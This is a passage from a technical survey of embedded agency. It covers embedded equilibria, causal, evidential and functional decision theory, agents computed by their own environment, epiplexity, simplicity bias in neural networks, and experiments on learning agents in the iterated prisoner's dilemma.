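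Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain that both will cooperate, but it still believes that if it defected, the other player would too. Cooperation is therefore its best choice, and since both players do cooperate, nothing contradicts its beliefs. Now suppose instead that nearly all of the ε goes to the case in which the agent defects alone. The agent again becomes certain that both will cooperate, but it now expects to get 3 by defecting, so its best choice depends on what it believes about an action it is certain it won't take.

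An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a common standard. The agents know one another's policies and agree on a dependency distribution, which weights the universes that their relations allow. These relations might come from genetic kinship, or from a designer who makes an agent play against itself. The agents use the true probabilities for actions that occur and the dependency distribution for actions that don't. Policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is the best by this standard.

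Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, for a dependency distribution in which the others' policies stay fixed. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if the dependency distribution makes their moves match, but it is not a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players receive private signals from a common source, and a player who ignores its signal still expects the others to follow theirs. The definition of an embedded equilibrium takes the dependency distribution as given, so it isn't enough to determine whether two similar agents ought to cooperate.

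Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents come close to these equilibria in the long run:

| Setting | Extra condition | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs, where everyone sees every move | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Repeated game with known payoffs, where everyone sees every move | All agents have the same mixture over universes | An embedded equilibrium |
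| General environments with private observations and unknown rewards | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which private histories act as correlated signals |

Every result in the table assumes that each agent has a grain of truth, gives every history and action a positive probability, and plans perfectly over an unlimited horizon. Under these assumptions, for any margin ε, there is a finite time after which the rest of the game is within ε of an equilibrium of the relevant kind, with probability greater than 1 − ε. The proof for subjective equilibria in repeated games is short because the agents choose their best policies by assumption, and their predictions approach the truth by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

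None of these theorems implies that the agents will cooperate. When α is 0.03, the agents in the repeated game settle on mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

In general environments, a decoupled agent can also cooperate, because it can believe that its environment reacts to its current action. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives probability α to an environment that copies each of its moves, and it starts to cooperate under the same condition on α. In this game, the agent is wrong to think that its cooperation causes the other player's, but it never sees anything that contradicts this belief. The subjective equilibria of coupled and decoupled agents are mathematically equivalent in general environments. Meulemans and colleagues still prefer the coupled explanation, because they find a high α easier to justify for an identical agent than for an ad hoc copying environment.

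### Whether correlation is a reason to act

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. In the four-universe example, the other player's type is fixed before the agent moves, with a 50 per cent chance of being a cooperator. The agent's action cannot change this, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2. A causal agent changes the weights of universes when it receives a percept but not when it acts. While planning, it treats its action as imposed on the universe from outside.

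A causal decision theorist can accept that the two players' moves are correlated and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both a liking for smoking and cancer. Giving up smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Similarly, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate, but doesn't cause the copy to do so. Whatever the copy does, the agent would have got 1 more by defecting.

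Evidential decision theorists answer the smoking example by saying that people who notice that they like smoking have already received the bad news, so deciding to smoke adds little. The same thing happened in the second round of the four-universe game, when p and q became almost equal. This answer doesn't help the causal theorist against an exact copy, though, because an agent can know all its inclinations and still not know what it will decide.

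Meulemans and colleagues treat an embedded agent's choice as a product of its policy, which is part of the universe, rather than as an intervention from outside. In a deterministic universe, the agent's action was settled from the start, and its deliberation is part of how the action comes about. When the agent considers an action, it rules out every universe in which it acts differently and calculates its expected reward in those that remain. It acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in, although its choice doesn't change which universe that is.

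This reply is most convincing for exact copies. If both players run the same deterministic program, no possible universe contains a lone defector, so the causal calculation relies on outcomes that the agent knows can't occur. The reply is weaker for players who are merely similar. In the four-universe example, a cooperator can meet a defector, and we can coherently ask what the agent would gain if the other player's type stayed the same. Even if a choice is an event inside the universe, we still have to decide what to hold fixed when we imagine a different choice.

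The success of evidential agents doesn't settle the matter either. Two evidential copies get 2 each and two causal copies get 1 each, which looks like a practical refutation of causal decision theory. A causal theorist can answer that a causal agent never had the chance to get 2, since its copy was going to defect, and it would have got 0 by cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building their theory on evidential choice. Evidential choice allows forms of cooperation that causal choice doesn't, and it needs only conditional probabilities, which current AI prediction models estimate. These are good reasons to study such agents, but a causal theorist could accept both. The paper also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time.

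### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, recommends cooperating with copies but doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. The agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would happen if that function had a different output everywhere it is computed. Two copies compute the same function, so they should cooperate. The gene in the smoking example doesn't compute the smoker's decision, so its correlation with smoking is no reason to quit.

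Functional decision theory also differs from evidential decision theory when the agent already knows that the outcome is good. Suppose a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver is an excellent judge of character and will take the traveller to town only if she expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the traveller is already safe, and paying would bring no further benefit or evidence of one, so evidential decision theory recommends not paying. Functional decision theory recommends paying, because the driver's prediction depended on how the traveller would decide at this point.

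| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Four universes, first round | Cooperate | Defect | Depends on whether the players compute the same function |
| Smoking gene, if a liking for smoking isn't already known | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Driver, after arriving in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe evaluate each action given everything they have already observed, so they wouldn't pay the driver either. The paper sets functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. A function can have only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if the output were different means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

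A coupled prior avoids this problem because it needs only probabilities. It also treats partial similarity the same way as exact similarity, whereas some earlier work on cooperation required agents to read each other's source code or receive a single similarity score. But a coupled prior doesn't distinguish between correlations due to shared code and correlations due to something like the smoking gene.

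### Agents that predict their own later actions

Evidential agents can also differ in how they treat their own future actions. The ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues plans as if it will control all of them. Wyeth studies an agent that chooses only its current action and predicts the rest from a joint mixture over actions and percepts. In an example he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn from its own past behavior that it misbehaves there.

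But such an agent may distrust itself for no good reason, like the agent that never entered the room with the button. Planning the whole sequence would avoid this mistake, but it would require assuming that radiation can't interfere with the plan. Wyeth suspects some trade-off between the two is unavoidable.

Wyeth tried to prove that if an agent is almost certain of its own future policy, it acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment. He has since marked this theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth had also not yet studied how his agent plays against copies of itself.

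### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The same weakness affects the equilibrium results. By Proposition 4.29 of Meulemans and colleagues, any set of deterministic policies in a general environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Dogmatic beliefs like those in Leike and Hutter's construction are enough, because no agent ever departs from its policy to test them. Knowing that agents in a general environment have reached a subjective equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out any deterministic behaviour.

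An agent that knows the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can't justify cooperating forever with a player who always defects, because cooperating brings it 0 in every round and defecting would bring at least 1 whatever the other player did. An agent that has to learn the payoffs might believe that defecting would also bring 0, and never defect to find out.

The proposition also applies to decoupled agents, and Meulemans and colleagues don't claim that coupling makes the problem worse. But coupling can make it worse, because a coupled agent may treat the departure itself as evidence that it is in a bad universe.

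Suppose an agent gets 0.5 a day at home. It can leave for good, after which it gets 1 a day if the outside is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. The agent considers two universes:

- In the safe universe, which has a weight of 0.89, the agent has a 1 in 89 chance of ever leaving.
- In the dangerous universe, which has a weight of 0.11, the agent is certain to leave sooner or later.

If the agent does leave, the chances of its leaving on any particular day are the same in both universes.

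A decoupled agent with the same beliefs about the outside leaves on the first day, because 0.89 is more than 0.5. The coupled agent calculates that leaving today has a probability proportional to 0.89 × 1/89 = 0.01 in the safe universe and to 0.11 in the dangerous one. If it left, it would therefore be 11/12 sure that the outside was dangerous. Leaving is worth about 0.08, so the agent stays at home.

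The calculation gives the same answer every day. Each day at home is evidence for the safe universe, because that is the universe where the agent probably never leaves. In time the agent becomes practically certain that the outside is safe, but it still doesn't go out. If the outside is safe, the agent has a grain of truth, and its predictions about what actually happens become almost perfect. A causal agent with the same prior would leave on the first day.

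Coupling can also have the opposite effect and encourage exploration. If leaving home were evidence of safety, an agent might leave even when its beliefs about the environment alone would keep it there.

Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, and they mention Thompson sampling as one approach. In this example, an agent that drew one of the two universes at random and planned for it would have an 89 per cent chance of leaving on the first day. Adapting such methods to coupled beliefs is still future work. They are also risky here, because the agent would be just as likely to leave if the outside were dangerous, and it couldn't come back.

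## What finite agents can use of the theory

The theory's ideal agents weigh infinitely many universes and consult oracles that no program can replace. A real agent has limited memory and limited time to act. No program computes K, so a real agent also can't compute the weights of a Solomonoff prior or the number of bits it shares with its surroundings. Some researchers have built these limits into the definition of an agent, while others have changed the measure of complexity or tested how much of the theory holds for neural networks.

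### An agent that its environment computes

In most of these theories, the agent's calculations take place nowhere in particular. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, move them into the environment in three stages:

1. They limit the agent's resources. Following Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, they fix a computer and ask which program earns the most on it within a given amount of memory and time per step. A program that is too slow has to take a default action.
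2. They put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines what the new version really is. It may leave the proposal alone, alter it or erase the agent. An outside device with unlimited power still runs the code.
3. They let the environment run the code as well. The agent is now a region of the environment, and its history is the series of contents of that region.

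The value of a history is then

V(past) = Σ ρ(next | past)·[γ·u(past, next) + V(past, next)],

where the sum covers everything the region might contain next. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each possibility, the utility function u scores the history from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight of that step. The optimal agent is the initial content with the highest value among those at most l bits long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write. Later versions of the agent can be longer, and there is no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

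One example is a square of cells in the Game of Life. Part of the square contains a pattern called the heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. A square of 10 by 10 cells has 2^100 possible starting patterns, each a possible agent, and the optimal agent is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. That agent may have to detect and avoid gliders, but it doesn't need to represent the utility function.

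Under this definition, everything that happens once the environment is running follows the environment's own rules. The only choice is the initial pattern, and Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers who choose it are also part of the environment.

The definition leaves ρ open. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution biased with everything we know about the world, though they would also accept an accurate model that isn't universal. The choice matters even more here than for AIXI, because ρ also determines what the agent's bits do. A pattern that works as a computer under the rules of the Game of Life would not work under most other rules.

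As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, a bad ρ can make any agent optimal. Suppose ρ gives weight 0.6 to a world where the utility is always 1 if the agent starts as a string s, and always 0 if it starts as anything else. Then s has an expected utility of at least 0.6, and every other string has at most 0.4.

Orseau and Ring also ask which environments most probably generated a given agent, but don't try to answer. A coupled prior gives one kind of answer, because under it, facts about the agent are evidence about its world.

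### Always smaller than the world

Lewandowski and colleagues, who use the agent's environment as their reference machine, study the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is too big for an agent to learn a final solution, so the agent should keep adapting. Earlier work usually imposed this condition by capping the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger!*, the condition follows from the agent's place inside an unbounded environment.

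The agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells. It reads an input from the surrounding cells, updates its internal state and writes an output. If the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect its internal state during one cycle, the rest of the world is a partially observable decision process for the agent. This is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, so the usual boundary between agent and environment follows from the construction.

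An automaton with n black-or-white cells has at most 2^n internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself. With ten cells, that takes at most 1,024 steps. A larger automaton can run longer before repeating, but the world has unlimited cells and can always contain a process with a longer cycle. The agent also has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily fine detail, and one of its steps may take many steps of the world.

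Finite agents have limited memory and speed, but a small automaton may still have room for the world's rules, which can be very short. An agent can also use its surroundings as extra memory, as the finite automaton in a Turing machine uses its unlimited tape. An agent that writes notes in the world can therefore produce sequences that it couldn't produce alone.

Lewandowski and colleagues measure continued adaptation by what they call interactivity:

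interactivity = K(next T steps) − K(next T steps | past),

where each step consists of an input and an output. This is roughly the algorithmic mutual information between the agent's past and its future. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its future is simple. If it tosses coins, it also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But an agent that keeps repeating a random string of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 without learning anything new. The paper presents the link between interactivity and adaptation as a speculative thesis, and this example is a reason to doubt it.

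The paper also claims that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity and never exceeds it by more than a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generated the whole record of its behaviour, but the record includes inputs from the world. Suppose the world sends an automaton with almost no capacity a random string of a million bits, and then sends the same string again. The second half of the record has a complexity of about a million bits, and the first half predicts nearly all of it, so the automaton's interactivity is about a million bits, far more than its capacity. The proof does work for an agent that receives no input.

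The experiments use such an agent, whose only input is its own previous action. Prediction error stands in for K, which is uncomputable. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the difference between their errors over the next few steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This is partly true by construction, because if both copies stay frozen, they make the same errors and the score is zero.

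Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, the predictor was linear, and the agent planned 10 steps ahead with a policy network of up to four layers. Policies with only linear layers kept up their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. Policies with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. The linear network did slightly better when it was wider and much better when it had more layers.

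A single linear layer can compute anything that a stack of linear layers can, so the benefit of depth must come from how the network learns. The ReLU networks may also have failed partly because they were hard to train. As the paper acknowledges, planning 10 steps ahead with four layers is like training a network 40 layers deep, which can be unstable.

### Counting the observer's time

Kolmogorov complexity does not count what an agent learns as new information if a short program could have derived it, however slowly. Several alternatives take running time into account. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that finish within a time limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 favours programs that are both short and fast, and, unlike Solomonoff's prior, it is computable. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures how long a nearly shortest program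 takes to produce an object.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures still leave out the observer. Their main example is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. A fast program with the seed written into it prints the output, so the time-bounded complexity is only 256 bits plus the generator's code. An observer without the seed can't find that program and has to treat the output as a million random bits.

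Epiplexity is their measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

length of P + expected log loss of P on X.

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. Both depend on T. Here is an example with invented numbers, in bits.

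| Program | Length | Log loss | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Short |
| Recognises many common patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 | Moderate |
| Simulates the exact process | 500 | 600,000 | 600,500 | Very long |

An observer with a moderate amount of time needs the most elaborate model. The epiplexity is 20,000 bits for that observer, compared with 100 for one with very little time and 500 for one with enough time to simulate the process.

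Finzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes only 8 bits. The researchers trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15, which is periodic, perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, which gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

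Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate steps. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. Epiplexity at first rose with computing power, probably because the networks were learning how moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the rule itself.

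An agent with limited time may need a program much longer than the world's own. Facts about gliders and collisions follow from the world's rule, so by Kolmogorov's measure they add few bits to it, but an agent that doesn't know them can't make its predictions in time. A successful agent therefore need not be simple, even when the program for its world is short.

Calculation can also add information for such an agent. Under Levin's conservation law, no short program can add much algorithmic information about the world. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if pseudorandom generators exist, a short, fast program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method have short descriptions, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about good play. By this standard, the astronomer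 who calculates an eclipse also learns something.

For an observer with limited time, the number of bits shared also may not be the same in both directions. If y is easy to calculate from x but x is hard to recover from y, describing y and then x can take more bits than describing x and then y. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations, functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, assuming such functions exist. I(x:y) relies on the two orders giving the same total, so it has no exact counterpart for such an observer.

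Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of data order using records of chess games. They trained one set of networks on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves, so that the second set had to predict the moves that led to a given position. The second order was harder and gave a higher epiplexity. Both sets did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were much better at evaluating which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

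Experiments measure far more epiplexity than has been proved to exist. If one-way functions exist, there is data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of its length, but for a million bits that logarithm is only about 20. The measured values are estimates that depend on the kind of network and how well it was trained.

### Simplicity in networks and in data

A learner needs some bias to generalise. If each of 1,000 photographs is labelled "cat" or "not cat", there are 2^1000 possible sets of labels, almost all of them incompressible. A learner that considered every set equally likely could see 999 labels and still predict the last no better than chance. Real labels are far more regular than most of these sets. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too.

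Sterkenburg describes a 2025 Bayesian analysis in which Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the networks' side of this claim. They define a network's prior probability for a function f as, roughly, the chance that the network computes f when its weights are random. They report that this probability tracks 2^−K̃(f), where K̃(f) is an estimate of f's complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces.

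For example, a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output computes one of 2^128 functions, and we can write each function as a string of 128 answers. Under a uniform prior, every function has a probability of 2^−128. If the network's prior followed the formula exactly, a function with an estimated complexity of 30 bits would have a probability of about 2^−30. There are roughly 2^k functions of complexity k, so the larger number of complex functions would offset their lower individual probabilities, and each level of complexity would have about the same total probability.

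Other recent results are theorems about the weights themselves. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. It describes a similar result by Arthur Jacot, who proved in 2025 that the weight norm a function requires is equivalent to the size of a binary circuit that computes it. Mingard and colleagues proved another equivalence for two-layer networks with weights limited to three values. These theorems link small weights to simple functions, but they don't guarantee that training will find the smallest weights.

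The match between networks and data suggests that a simplicity prior suits many real problems, which the mathematics alone couldn't establish. But it is weak evidence that agents share structure with their environments. A network with random weights is biased toward simplicity before it has seen any data, so this bias can't contain much information about a particular world. Engineers also keep the network designs that work on their data, so selection may explain some of the match.

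Sterkenburg's objection to Solomonoff's predictor applies here too, because the result depends on how we measure description length. The features that are simplest for a network can also differ from those that seem simplest to us. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites a paper which found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely too much on texture. Making them rely more on shape improved their accuracy and robustness.

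### What compressors can't measure

The Lempel-Ziv estimate is only an upper bound on K, because a compressed file and its decompressor form a program for the original that may not be the shortest. The estimate is far too high for the binary digits of π, because Lempel-Ziv compression finds no useful pattern in them. A network prior that tracks the estimate could therefore give very little weight to functions that a Solomonoff prior favours.

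A better compressor gives a lower estimate of a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, but we can't tell from it how far the estimate is from the true value. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed system of axioms, there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string has complexity above L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

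The same limit applies to shared information, because I(x:y) can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant. So such a system can't prove that a particular agent shares much more than L bits with its environment. We can still have strong evidence that it does. If we watch someone toss a coin a million times and write the results into both the agent and its environment, the agent and environment almost certainly share about a million bits.

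Estimates of shared information are less reliable than estimates of K, because they subtract one upper bound from others and so can be too high or too low. A compressor may, for example, detect long repeats but miss the pattern in π.

| Pair of strings, a million bits each | Estimated I(x:y) | True I(x:y) |
|---|---|---|
| The same digits of π twice | About 1,000,000 | At most a few hundred, if the program for π is that short |
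| A random message and its encryption with a short key | About 0 | Nearly 1,000,000 |

One of the two methods that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity has this weakness. It adds up how far a network's loss during training exceeds its final loss, in effect subtracting one description length from another. They acknowledge that the result isn't a rigorous bound. Their other method records enough information to reconstruct the trained network, so it gives a real description, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower. Both methods rank datasets in a similar order, although the faster method's estimates are usually several times larger.

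### Learning to predict oneself and others

Neural networks can also approximate agents that predict their own actions together with everything else. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. These payoffs are each 1 lower than those Meulemans and colleagues use in their theory.

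Their method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents in that theory:

1. A small recurrent network learns to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards from the history of the game. It starts with 200,000 games between randomly generated players.
2. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option. It multiplies the network's own probability of taking that action by exp(0.01·Q), where Q is the average simulated reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
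3. After 20,000 games, a new network trains on all the games so far, so that its predictions include the agent's improved behaviour. The whole cycle runs 30 times.

Each cycle changes the policy only slightly. If the network predicts a 50 per cent probability of cooperation, and the simulated reward is 15 points higher for cooperating, the probability rises to about 54 per cent.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly based on its rewards. These agents don't learn a model of the other player or simulate future rounds.

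In the main experiment, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players. A simple player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent they faced. Two further experiments removed part of this setup.

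| Training | PPI agents | A2C agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and simple opponents, type unknown | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Learning and simple opponents, type known | Defect | Defect |
| Learning opponents only | Defect | Defect |

The agents converged to these outcomes over 10 runs with different random seeds. The paper plots how often they cooperated but doesn't give exact rates.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. Playing against many simple opponents teaches an agent to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it without changing the network's weights. Another learner can exploit this adaptation by rewarding cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeping the larger share of the payoff. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the change.

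They tested each step of this explanation separately. New agents did learn to exploit a fixed agent that had trained only against simple opponents. The new agents earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Pairs of PPI extortioners became more cooperative when they then trained against each other. Pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

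The results give little support to an explanation based on shared structure. Two learners that play only each other defect even though they are built and trained in the same way. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about a similar player should cooperate more easily when it knows that its opponent is another learner, but the agents also defected when they knew this. A2C agents cooperated without jointly modeling their own and their opponent's actions.

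Similarity could still affect the PPI agents' behaviour. Their training data includes games from every earlier cycle, and both players may have cooperated more in later cycles. If so, an agent's own first move would be evidence about which cycle the game resembles, and so about what the other player will do. Weis and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

They also analyse where PPI training can settle. The network determines the policy, the policy determines the games, and the games are the next network's training data. In what they call a predictive equilibrium, no change to the network would improve its predictions of the games it produces. They prove that, under some technical conditions, such equilibria exist if the agents can randomise over networks. They also prove that, with a perfect world model, these equilibria correspond to subjective embedded equilibria. The theorem allows mutual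 defection as well as cooperation, so it can't explain why the agents cooperated.

A single-round game would be a better test of shared structure, because extortion needs later rounds to reward or punish the other player and evidential reasoning doesn't. If agents cooperated more in single rounds when their opponents' networks shared more weights with their own, extortion couldn't be the reason.
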